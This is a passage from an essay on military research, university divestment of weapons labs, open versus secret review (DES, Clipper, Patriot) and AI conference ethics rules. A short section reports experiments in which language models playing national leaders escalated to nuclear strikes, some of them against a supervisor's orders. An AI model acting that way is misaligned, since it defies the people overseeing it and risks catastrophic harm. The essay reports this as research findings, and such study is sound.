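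In April 1969 a coalition of antiwar groups demanded that Stanford end all classified research on campus and at SRI, along with all work on chemical warfare and counterinsurgency, secret or not. Students occupied an electronics laboratory for nine days and used its print shop to publish their proposals. One proposal, reproduced online in Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*, was to make Stanford and SRI a center of research for peaceful purposes.

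A committee of students and faculty split over what to do with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Most members wanted to sell SRI to itself under a contract forbidding chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Others thought such clauses were too vague to enforce and preferred to sell SRI for the best price and spend the money well. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and convert it. SRI's employees had little sympathy for any restrictions.

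In May the trustees decided to part with SRI without restrictions, because they thought restrictions would cripple it. The clauses forbidding certain research were probably the best chance of restraining SRI, since they would have ended particular kinds of work there instead of merely changing its owner. But enforcing them would have required someone to inspect a contractor's secret work for decades, and Stanford was trying to get out of that role.

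SRI agreed to pay Stanford 1% of its gross revenue, up to a total of $25 million. The payments were presumably annual, so at its 1969 revenue of $58 million, SRI would have needed about 43 years to pay the full amount. Stanford's trustees gave up their power to elect SRI's directors.

Stanford's faculty senate passed rules in April 1969 that effectively ended classified research on campus. The university's electronics laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that no longer qualified. One of those laboratories closed, and 25 of its staff took $800,000 in contracts to SRI, headquartered a couple of miles away. Six others started their own businesses. At least 40% of the forbidden work, by value, seems to have moved to a place where Stanford had less say. Some of the remaining $1.2 million in work may have ended, in which case the rules did stop some classified research.

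SRI kept some links with the campus for a time after Stanford gave it up. In February 1971, activists accused SRI of using Stanford's computer center for war research, according to A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*. The archive also holds an SRI order to close its account at the center, effective the day after the accusation.

### How much the universities had checked

Universities mostly hadn't been examining this work closely, so giving it up removed less scrutiny than it might have. MIT discussed changing or cutting its ties to the two laboratories in 1956 and 1963 and did nothing. Chan and colleagues recount that in 1965 an MIT visiting committee warned about the laboratories' growth and their effect on education, not about technical risks such as a failure in a missile's guidance.

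In 1966 Stanford's administration admitted, under pressure, that a campus laboratory had been running a study for the CIA for eight years. A faculty group then spent a year surveying classified projects and largely endorsed the existing arrangements. The public learned about the Stanford Research Institute's chemical weapons research from leaks, apparently with help from insiders. The University of Michigan had a committee to review research proposals, but The Michigan Daily reported that the committee had rejected proposals only three times since it began in 1968. A security guard kept the president of the student government out of one of the committee's meetings.

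These committees asked whether secret work belonged at a university. The laboratories and their military customers were responsible for finding technical faults, and they tested missiles in flight both before and after the separation. At least for accidents and errors, this history therefore only weakly supports the premise that refused work gets less scrutiny.

When MIT gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory, it lost influence over the laboratory's weapons projects. Its standing committee had been able to delay the proposal for a major nuclear missile, and an institution that can delay a project can also ask for changes to it. Morgan and colleagues list easier decisions, without MIT's hierarchy, among the benefits of the laboratory's independence. But MIT had this influence for less than a year, and used it in a way that made the laboratory leave.

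Draper still drew public attention after the separation. One group of protesters began demonstrating at the laboratory in 1973 and continued for years. In 1983, Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted on a measure to make the city a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened Draper's missile work. Draper campaigned hard against the measure, MIT's president also opposed it, and voters rejected it by 60% to 40%.

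### The laboratory that MIT kept

MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory because Johnson judged that its programs complied with the rule against operational weapons. MIT had set it up off campus, near an airfield, in the early 1950s to work on air defense at the Air Force's request. By the 1980s, missile defense research was a major part of its program. Senior MIT officials hold security clearances that let them oversee the laboratory, and several cleared professors sit on its advisory board. This amounts to a form of cleared review by a university, and a complaint by the MIT physicist Theodore Postol severely tested it.

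The complaint grew out of a missile-defense test in June 1997. A Pentagon contractor, TRW, used data from the test to evaluate its software for telling warheads from decoys. A former TRW engineer, Nira Schwartz, had already sued the company, alleging that it had misrepresented how well the software worked. The Justice Department had to decide whether to join the lawsuit, so the Pentagon's missile-defense office arranged for five scientists to review the software. Two came from Lincoln, two from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory and one from Aerospace, according to MIT News. Their report, finished in January 1999, was secret and meant for about a dozen readers. The Justice Department did not join the lawsuit.

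The reviewers' report concluded that the test results were valid and that the system could distinguish warheads from decoys, according to a later summary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2007). Postol read a censored copy, came to believe that the report was fraudulent, and took the allegation to MIT's president in the spring of 2001.

Secrecy caused trouble from the start. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006), an MIT committee's account of the delays, explains that the vice president who would normally handle such a case was a Canadian citizen and could not get a clearance, so the provost had to handle it. In March 2002 the provost appointed Edward Crawley, a professor of aeronautics who had a clearance, to conduct a preliminary inquiry. In a draft that summer, Crawley found no misconduct and "no credible evidence of technical error", according to CorpWatch's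 *USA*. Postol objected that the draft contradicted a report by congressional auditors. In the final version, Crawley again found no misconduct, but listed six questions that the inquiry could not settle and recommended a full investigation.

MIT wanted outside experts with clearances to conduct the investigation. In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency, the successor to the office that had commissioned the review, refused to show them the documents, saying their work was not "essential" to a classified contract. The Pentagon had just invoked the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Reynolds*, to keep some of the same documents out of Schwartz's lawsuits. A court then dismissed the suits. The agency later classified Crawley's report, including the six questions.

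The agency argued that the FBI and the congressional auditors had already cleared the five reviewers. MIT answered that neither had addressed Crawley's questions. The auditors had written that they could not vouch for the accuracy of the reviewers' work. The dispute lasted 33 months. In early 2006 the Pentagon began its own investigation under Brendan Godfrey, who ran the Air Force's office for scientific research. At MIT's insistence, an outside adviser, Norman Augustine, took part and could see everything except documents covered by the state secrets privilege.

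Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, examined the six questions and found no basis for the charges. That March, almost six years after the complaint, MIT's provost reported this finding in a letter to the faculty, along with the investigation's recommendation to publicly exonerate the two Lincoln scientists (Reif, 2007, *Letter and report on investigation into research misconduct*).

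Postol did not accept the result. "The report basically verifies every allegation I have made," he told The Tech. In an article in The Tech (2008), he also argued that Lincoln's managers had been heavily involved in a supposedly independent study, and that this involvement was itself scientific fraud.

The two sides also disagreed about the delay. Canizares and colleagues attributed most of it to the Pentagon, but they also criticized Postol for repeatedly breaking confidentiality and for changing the allegation over time. Postol maintained that nobody needed secret documents to investigate. MIT's administration replied in the faculty newsletter that without those documents an investigation could neither identify the questions nor answer them. MIT was plainly right on this narrow point, since the questions were in a classified report. But an agency that can make the questions secret has a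 great deal of control over who gets to answer them.

Godfrey's findings concerned the conduct of two scientists and did not settle whether the missile defense would work in a real attack. Godfrey also worked for the Defense Department, which included the agency that had commissioned the disputed review, so people who already distrusted the Pentagon had little reason to be reassured.

Still, Lincoln's tie to MIT provided some scrutiny. Postol could publicly accuse a military laboratory of fraud and remain a professor at the university that ran it. MIT had a misconduct procedure that applied to Lincoln's staff, and its leaders pressed the Pentagon for years to allow an investigation. The procedure did not cover the three reviewers from other laboratories, and it would not have covered Draper's employees after 1973. A university that gives up a laboratory therefore removes a real check on it,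 though a slow one that the Pentagon can block. This is only one case, and an unusual one, since Canizares and colleagues knew of no other misconduct proceeding at MIT that had required classified information.

### What campus rules keep out

American campus rules on classified research mostly restrict secrecy, whereas bans at some universities in Germany, Japan and South Korea restrict research for military purposes. MIT's policy required the provost's approval for any secret project on campus, and no provost gave it between 1975 and 2002. In 2002 a faculty committee, Chan and colleagues, recommended that MIT allow no classified research on campus and that no student need a clearance to write a thesis. The committee also wanted MIT to help professors do secret work elsewhere, by holding their clearances and giving them access to classified material at Lincoln or at Draper, which MIT had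 given up three decades earlier over its weapons work.

Carnegie Mellon University, a leading center of AI research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, as Widder notes. By default, its researchers must be free to publish. The university allows restricted work in "semi-autonomous units" outside its academic departments, and inside the departments by exception. Its computer science school counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as "non-weapons" research because the university itself had not put any weapons on it. A professor there can therefore do extensive military work without breaking any rule.

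This kind of rule has a clear advantage for safety, because anyone can check the military research that stays on campus. Universities have threatened to refuse work to protect that openness. In 1984 the Pentagon proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict the publication of some unclassified findings. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House that their universities would refuse to do sensitive unclassified research on those terms. The Pentagon's research chief took their side, and a 1985 presidential directive said that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that where national security required control, the government should use formal classification. Other pressures also led to the directive, so the threat may not have been decisive, but it was credible because the Pentagon wanted the research and could not easily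 get it elsewhere.

The rules don't make classified work any more open. Under the arrangement Chan and colleagues recommended, MIT students can't write theses that depend on classified work and professors have to leave campus to see it, so it has fewer potential critics than research on campus.

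## What open review finds, and what AI conferences turn away

Losing critics makes a military system less safe only if those critics would have found faults that its builders and official testers missed. This is hard to check, because secrecy usually hides the faults as well as the design. But in a few computing cases, outsiders eventually learned enough to compare their findings with what insiders had known.

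### A cipher whose designers were ahead

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher that banks and civilian agencies could share. IBM submitted one, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, advised on it. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The bureau published the whole algorithm so that companies could build it, but IBM and the NSA kept their reasons for the design secret. Critics were especially suspicious of the S-boxes, eight tables of numbers that scramble the data in each of the cipher's 16 rounds. Some feared that the NSA had used them to plant a weakness only it could exploit.

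Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the encrypted versions. Differences that appear more often than chance would predict reveal information about the key. The attack broke several other ciphers, but DES held up surprisingly well, and Biham and Shamir found that even small changes to the S-boxes made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's design team, explained why in the IBM Journal of Research and Development. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

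The designers, who worked in secret, were therefore about 16 years ahead of the open researchers, and the suspicions about the S-boxes were wrong. The case is a good counterexample to the idea that less examined systems are less safe.

The critics were right about the key, though. DES keys have 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion of them. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The NSA could do the same arithmetic, but it had little reason to object to a short key because it reads other people's messages. Outsiders contributed independence more than skill here, but they later contributed skill too. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published another attack, linear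 cryptanalysis. The S-boxes were not especially good at resisting it, although it needed too much data to be very practical.

Keeping the first attack secret also left other people exposed. Designers of civilian ciphers couldn't defend against a method they had never heard of, and the method broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s.

DES shows that a small secret group can do better than researchers working in the open if it has better experts, as the NSA did in the 1970s. Military AI looks different, since civilian laboratories lead the research, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that militaries worldwide worry about lacking the AI expertise to keep their doctrine and regulations up to date.

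### The flaw in the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen when they had legal authority. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. But the government let a few outside experts study it that year, and they found no weakness.

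To make wiretaps possible, each chip sent a 128-bit block of data before a conversation. The block contained the chip's identity and an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything unless the block passed a check, so users couldn't leave it out.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype encryption card that used the same system, and in 1994 he published a flaw in the check. It was only 16 bits long, so a block of random data would pass about once in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) tries. A computer could feed random blocks to its own card until one passed, then send that block in place of the real one. The receiving chip would accept it and the conversation would be securely encrypted, but the police would get nothing useful from the block. The search took Blaze's computer less than an hour, which was too slow for starting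 a phone call but practical for email and stored files.

Blaze, an outsider with a prototype, found the fault quickly and without knowing how the Skipjack cipher worked. When the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, outside cryptographers attacked weakened versions of it but did not break the full one. So the NSA's work on the cipher was sound, as it had been on DES, and the fault was in the key escrow system around it. The earlier reviewers had looked mainly at the cipher.

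The flaw threatened wiretaps but didn't harm the chip's users, many of whom would have welcomed it. Clipper failed mainly because the plan was unpopular from the start and hardly anyone bought the devices. For military AI, the case suggests that outsiders may not need design documents to find flaws if they can experiment on a working system, but militaries don't give skeptical academics prototype weapons to test.

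### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base was supposed to shoot down Scuds, but it never fired. The best account of why is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO).

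When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and searches only that area, called the range gate. If it finds nothing there, it treats the detection as a false alarm. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was

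360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift as the system kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

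These distances assume that a Scud flies at about 2,000 meters per second. GAO elsewhere gives its speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 meters. The difference hardly matters, because the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and Patriot officials said that the system loses a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours.

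Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors cancel when the computer subtracts one from the other. Skeel learned that programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot track fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they had added it to only some of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the full error of a third of a second remained, and a rounding error that would have been harmless became deadly.

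The Army had some warning. American commanders didn't attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on February 11 the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The office had corrected software ready on February 16. On February 21 it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause problems, without saying how long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery for so long.

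The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that say it arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24, the day before the attack. Even without the new software, the crew could have reset the clock by rebooting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

It is hard to say that open review would have prevented this. A professor reading a published paper on the Patriot would be very unlikely to have noticed a missing step in its code. But the Israelis had already found the fault by recording what the system did. Simple arithmetic then shows that if eight hours produce a 20% shift, 20 hours will produce 50%. According to GAO, the Army didn't use the Israeli data for that calculation. Anyone with the data could have done it, but few people had access to it.

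The failure also came from using the system in conditions it wasn't designed for. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and to run for only a few hours before moving. Brittle AI models are prone to similar failures, and an independent tester is more likely than the builder to check what happens if the crew ignores the designers' assumptions.

### How many Scuds the Patriots hit

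The Patriot clearly failed at Dhahran, but for a while the Army believed it had otherwise been a triumph. According to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), Patriots fired on about 44 Scuds, roughly 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. The Army reported an overall success rate of 96% in March 1991, then lowered it to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992.

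Even the last figure relied on a loose definition of success. In 1992 the Army told Congress that Patriots had hit 40% of their targets in Israel and 70% in Saudi Arabia, or about 59% overall, but it did not claim that every hit had destroyed a warhead. It had high confidence that the warhead was destroyed in only 25% of cases.

The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* explains why the early numbers were so high. A Patriot explodes near its target instead of on impact, and the computer recorded a "probable kill" whenever the explosion happened close to the Scud's estimated position. It could do so even when the Patriot exploded at six times the distance at which it was likely to destroy a warhead. Crews fired 158 Patriots, at least 45% of them at debris or false targets, partly because the Iraqi Scuds tended to break up in flight.

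The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of success, although some units had not looked for damage. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer searched for it, often after someone had filled in the craters. The Army relied on a summary that included cases in which crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

The people who assessed the Patriot had access to all the secret data but little independence. Most worked for the office that managed it or for related Army offices, and they had help from Raytheon, its main manufacturer. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for this analysis.

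The best-known outside critic was Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who later accused reviewers at Lincoln Laboratory of fraud. Postol first compared reports of damage in Israel from before and after the Patriots arrived. There was more damage afterward, and though the difference was not statistically significant, it was hard to reconcile with a success rate of 96%. Postol and an MIT colleague, George Lewis, then studied television footage. Of 31 attempted interceptions that they could see, Postol counted 24 clear misses and two or possibly three hits, none of which seemed to have destroyed the warhead.

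Auditors with access to the Army's data agreed that its claims were too high. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of success in about 9% of engagements, or roughly four Scuds, and weaker evidence in another 16%. An analyst at the Congressional Research Service applied the Army's methods and concluded that the Patriot may have destroyed one warhead. Israel's wartime defense minister and its military chief later said the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

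The auditors didn't accept Postol's method either. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), published nine days after that report, concludes that television footage cannot establish how many Scuds the Patriots hit. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, compared with 120 to 250 on test ranges, so a Patriot and a Scud could move up to 70 meters relative to each other between frames. A single camera also can't measure depth, and experts disputed Postol's estimate of the size of the explosions.

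The cameras' slow speed is a good reason to doubt a claimed miss of 50 meters, but many of Postol's estimates were several hundred meters, and it casts little doubt on those. The other objections are more serious, since a wrong scale would distort every distance.

The American Physical Society appointed a panel of physicists in 1993 to examine the dispute. The panel included scientists from two nuclear weapons laboratories but used only unclassified material. In their article on its work, Sullivan and colleagues found the challenges to the video analysis "largely wanting" and said the Army should have used the tapes. They did not calculate a success rate of their own, and they could not check the Army's scores for individual Scuds because those were still secret. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) continued the argument for another 43 pages in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*.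 Robert Stein, a Raytheon manager, had been answering Postol since 1992.

Nobody has established the true rate, and probably nobody will, because of the missing data recordings. But the outsiders helped correct an exaggerated belief about a weapon that soldiers' lives depended on. The Army redid its assessment after congressional staff began to investigate, and the House committee warned that troops could be in danger if commanders relied on the old claims in another war.

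Postol could not have done this alone. Public criticism made the question hard to ignore, and auditors with access to the secret files then showed that the files did not support the Army's claims. Without their findings, the two sides might have kept arguing over blurry television footage.

The Patriot case therefore supports the premise that scrutiny improves safety, though it is better evidence for independence than for openness. The DES case limits the premise, because a capable secret team was ahead of everyone else. The Clipper case falls between the two. The premise is most likely to hold when insiders want a particular answer or share an assumption that nobody outside can question, and it is weakest when insiders are better than outsiders at finding the fault.

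### What open researchers can find in military AI

Outsiders can test the civilian models that militaries adapt, even though they can't examine a secret targeting system. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five commercial and freely available language models played the leaders of imaginary countries. Their options ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model simulated the consequences. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

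Xu and colleagues had similar results with 12 newer models in 2025. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning didn't solve the problem.

Neither experiment shows what a model would do inside a real command system, where officers would give it different instructions and check its advice. Much better models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, any laboratory can check this warning about escalation, the part of safety that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons leaves off its checklists. Researchers need somewhere to publish such work, and AI conferences are where most of their colleagues will read it.

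### The NeurIPS rule on lethality

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, adopted a code of ethics in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, described it as an initial version that had taken several years to develop and would change over time. The safety section of the *Code of Ethics* tells authors to consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, and rules out research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems".

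The clearest violation would be a paper on making an armed drone kill more of the people it attacks. The rule doesn't restrict who funds the research or where its authors work, so it allows a Pentagon grant for a general method, and even a paper from a weapons company. It also doesn't mention military logistics or military surveillance, though a separate part of the code covers surveillance.

The "primary goal" wording in the NeurIPS rule leaves out most of the research that ends up in weapons. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used program that finds objects in images, and announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research, partly because of its military uses. A program that finds dogs, bicycles and trucks does not have killing as its primary goal, so the rule would not have applied to it. Other researchers released a new version of YOLO about two months after Redmon's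 announcement.

"Lethality" is unclear too. The Pentagon often uses the word for fighting power in general, and missile engineers use it for an interceptor's ability to destroy a warhead. Under the second meaning, the rule might cover a better Patriot interceptor.

Target recognition is the hardest case. Suppose a new method raises the share of enemy tanks that a drone correctly identifies from 70% to 80%, and cuts the share of civilian trucks that it mistakes for tanks from 10% to 5%. The drone will kill more soldiers and fewer civilians. The authors could truthfully describe either effect as their goal, so a reviewer would have to decide which was primary.

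Robustness research, which tries to keep a model accurate in unfamiliar conditions, has the same problem. A targeting model that works in the desert as well as the forest makes fewer mistakes but is also a more effective weapon. Methods for testing such a model are easier to defend, because the military may reject a model that fails. Read literally, the rule would allow a paper on testing, and probably one whose main aim was to reduce mistaken attacks, but the code doesn't explicitly allow either.

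### How NeurIPS applies its rule

NeurIPS says it may reject work that violates the code, but its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) reserves rejection for rare cases of gross violation and says that ethics review is mainly meant to give authors feedback. Reviewers should ask whether a method "could be integrated into weapons or weapons systems". A great deal of AI could be, and a yes only calls for discussion. Because authors are anonymous during review, reviewers have to rely on what a paper discloses, so an author who calls the targets "vehicles" will have less trouble than one who says they are military vehicles.

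No rejection under the weapons rule appears to have become public. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 502 of that year's 13,321 submissions for ethics review, but did not say how many it rejected or whether any concerned weapons. In the main track, reviewers flagged 76 papers for inappropriate applications or impact and 53 for failing to comply with the code. Even if the two groups did not overlap and every paper in them was about weapons, which is very unlikely, they would make up 129 of the track's 12,345 submissions, or about 1%.

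A rejection could also stay hidden, because NeurIPS publishes ethics reviews only if the author agrees, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The guidelines mention misuse of autonomous weapons as an example of a concern reviewers might flag. Researchers who read the rule and sent their papers elsewhere would not appear in any statistic.

Figures from before the rule suggest that rejections on ethical grounds were very rare. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports one among 9,122 main-track submissions, but doesn't give the paper's subject. The conference accepted eight others after their authors made required changes. A separate track for datasets rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. In 2022 the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers, according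 to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022).

Reviewers also disagreed about which papers needed attention. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two committees. One flagged 23 papers on ethical grounds and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Whether a borderline paper on target recognition is flagged might therefore depend on who reads it. This uncertainty could discourage some authors from writing openly about military uses, even if NeurIPS never rejects a paper on ethical grounds.

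### What ICML asks for

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the largest AI conferences, adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code but left out the ban. ICML's *Research Ethics* for 2026 gives weapons as an example of an application directly connected to human rights. Authors should thoughtfully discuss the risks of such applications and may suggest ways to reduce them. They don't have to cover every speculative use of a general method.

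Researchers who name a military use are doing what ICML asks of them, but the same disclosure could count against a paper under the NeurIPS rule, which gives authors a reason to leave it out. Knowing the use also helps technical reviewers, because an error rate that is tolerable in software for counting parked cars may be unacceptable in software that chooses targets.

By its own wording, ICML accepts weapons papers that discuss their risks. A strict reviewer might still apply the NeurIPS ban, though, because ICML's page refers readers to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion.

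### Disagreement over reviewing military work

Some researchers would go much further than either conference. In *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, Cook (2021) looked at five years of papers from two conferences on AI and games and found 28 with military funding or military-affiliated authors, 15 of them from the latest year. The true number was probably higher, because most papers did not state their funding.

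Cook called on conferences and journals in the field to reject all submissions from people who work for armed forces, military schools, intelligence agencies or defense companies. Cook also asked them to reject work with stated military aims, including command, strategic planning and autonomous weapons, and to require anyone submitting other work to disclose indirect military funding.

One of Cook's reasons for refusal is that military authors get free criticism from reviewers, which helps armed forces achieve their aims. People who think refusal backfires agree that reviewers improve military work, but see this as a reason to keep reviewing it. A reviewer who spots an error in a planning program may save civilians from a mistaken attack, or may help an army win a war it should not be fighting. The value of the improvement depends a lot on the army and the war, and conference organizers can't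 know either in advance.

Cook's rule on affiliations would seriously harm safety. It would have excluded the 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which NeurIPS accepted, because one co-author, Paul Lushenko, works at the US Army War College. The paper argues for stricter regulation. It proposes extra oversight for any military system that needs modern AI to function, carries its risks, and helps to select targets or apply force with some autonomy, even if a human approves each attack. That would cover much of the targeting software that doesn't go through the Pentagon's senior review.

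The AI for Peace workshop took place in April 2026 at ICLR, another leading AI conference. In their call (2025), the organizers wrote that the main machine learning conferences had no formal space where researchers could discuss the use of their work in weapons. They wanted to trace how research reaches militaries and to learn from similar debates in physics and biology. Redmon was among the speakers. The workshop was quite different from a ban, because most of its aims require more open discussion of military AI. But its starting point was nonviolence, and few weapons developers would have felt comfortable there.

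In the paper they presented at the workshop, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia describe AI researchers as "implicated subjects", the scholar Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without controlling it or doing the harm themselves. Their examples include Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones and whose researchers have co-authored papers at major AI conferences.

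They want researchers to avoid military funding and collaboration where possible. They want those who can't avoid the money to examine how their research serves military agendas and look for collective ways to "sabotage" those agendas. This advice fits their view that the system is unjust, but it would give armed forces a reason to distrust outside experts and keep them away from important work. They recommend more critical discussion at conferences and do not propose closing them to military papers.

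Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want AI researchers to help make arms control possible. In their ICML 2026 paper, they argue that treaties depend on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

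No comparable instrument can show whether a military AI model will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz suggest research on monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI, and on how states could inspect code, training data or model weights without giving away too much. They admit that states may be unwilling to reveal this much, since an enemy could exploit any weakness an inspection exposed. Their hope that limits on computing power will reduce military risks is only a hypothesis. Such research would be hard to do well at a venue that turned away everyone who understood the weapons.

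### Conference rules compared with secrecy

The current rules keep very little safety-relevant military work out of open review. NeurIPS bans only research aimed mainly at lethality, and ICML doesn't ban weapons research at all. A paper that NeurIPS rejects can go to ICML, a defense journal or a preprint server, where researchers post papers without a conference's approval. It may reach fewer expert readers, but it will still be public.

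Secrecy limits outside review of defense AI much more than conference rules do. If NeurIPS dropped its rule, classified AI projects would be no easier for outsiders to examine. The amount of classified work has probably grown fast. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Much of this spending isn't secret, but very little of the work it funds will be published at conferences.

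Secrecy may also spread to research that is now open. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments could restrict what AI researchers publish or where they travel as civilian advances become more useful to armed forces. A university laboratory that takes classified funding might have to stop publishing some of its work. Open review would then lose far more than the few papers an ethics committee might turn away.

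A rule as broad as Cook's would do more damage if large conferences adopted it, because many people who know how military systems fail work for the military or its suppliers. The rule could keep their papers out of the venues where independent experts are most likely to read them. Even then, it would affect only papers their authors were free to publish.

The main problem with the NeurIPS rule is probably that it rewards vagueness about military uses. NeurIPS could mostly fix this by stating that it welcomes research on errors, testing and escalation in weapons, and by asking authors to name any military purpose. It could still refuse papers mainly about killing more effectively.

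## What outside experts have achieved by taking part

Experts can also try to make weapons safer by working with the people who build and buy them. The argument that refusal backfires depends on those who stay having some influence. Military AI is too new to provide much evidence of such influence, but nuclear weapons have a long record. The strongest example from that record is a panel of three physicists who reviewed the safety of American warheads in 1990.

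### Three physicists and the nuclear stockpile

In an accident, stray electricity, fire or a hard blow might set off a nuclear explosion in a warhead. More likely, the conventional explosive around the plutonium burns or detonates and scatters the plutonium without a nuclear explosion. Such detonations contaminated wide areas twice, after American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

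In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million on the chance that a warhead would explode prematurely in an accident. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, had worked out how to meet it by 1972. They put two switches, called strong links, between the firing circuit and any outside power. One closes only when an operator enters a code, and the other only when the weapon senses the motion of its planned flight. Each has less than a one in a thousand chance of letting stray power through, so if they fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than

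1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third part, the weak link, breaks in extreme heat before the strong links can fail, which leaves the weapon unable to arm.

Sandia also recommended an explosive that is much harder to set off. According to the House Armed Services Committee panel's report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a blow at about 100 miles per hour can detonate conventional explosive, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 miles per hour or more. But the safer explosive has only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it is heavier for the same yield.

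The armed forces adopted both changes slowly. At the start of 1990, only a quarter of the stockpile had the insensitive explosive. Robert Peurifoy, who ran weapon development at Sandia from 1973, had spent years warning officials about older weapons, including the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried while on alert. He and a colleague had some success with new weapons by refusing to approve any that lacked the safer circuits, but the older weapons stayed in service. In the spring of 1990, The Washington Post reported the problems, with Peurifoy as an important source, and in June the defense secretary temporarily took the SRAM-A off alert.

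The House Armed Services Committee wanted its own review. It chose Sidney Drell of Stanford as chairman and two other members: John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley. The energy secretary promised his department's full cooperation. The three received classified briefings and finished their report in December 1990, with their assessments of individual weapons in a secret section.

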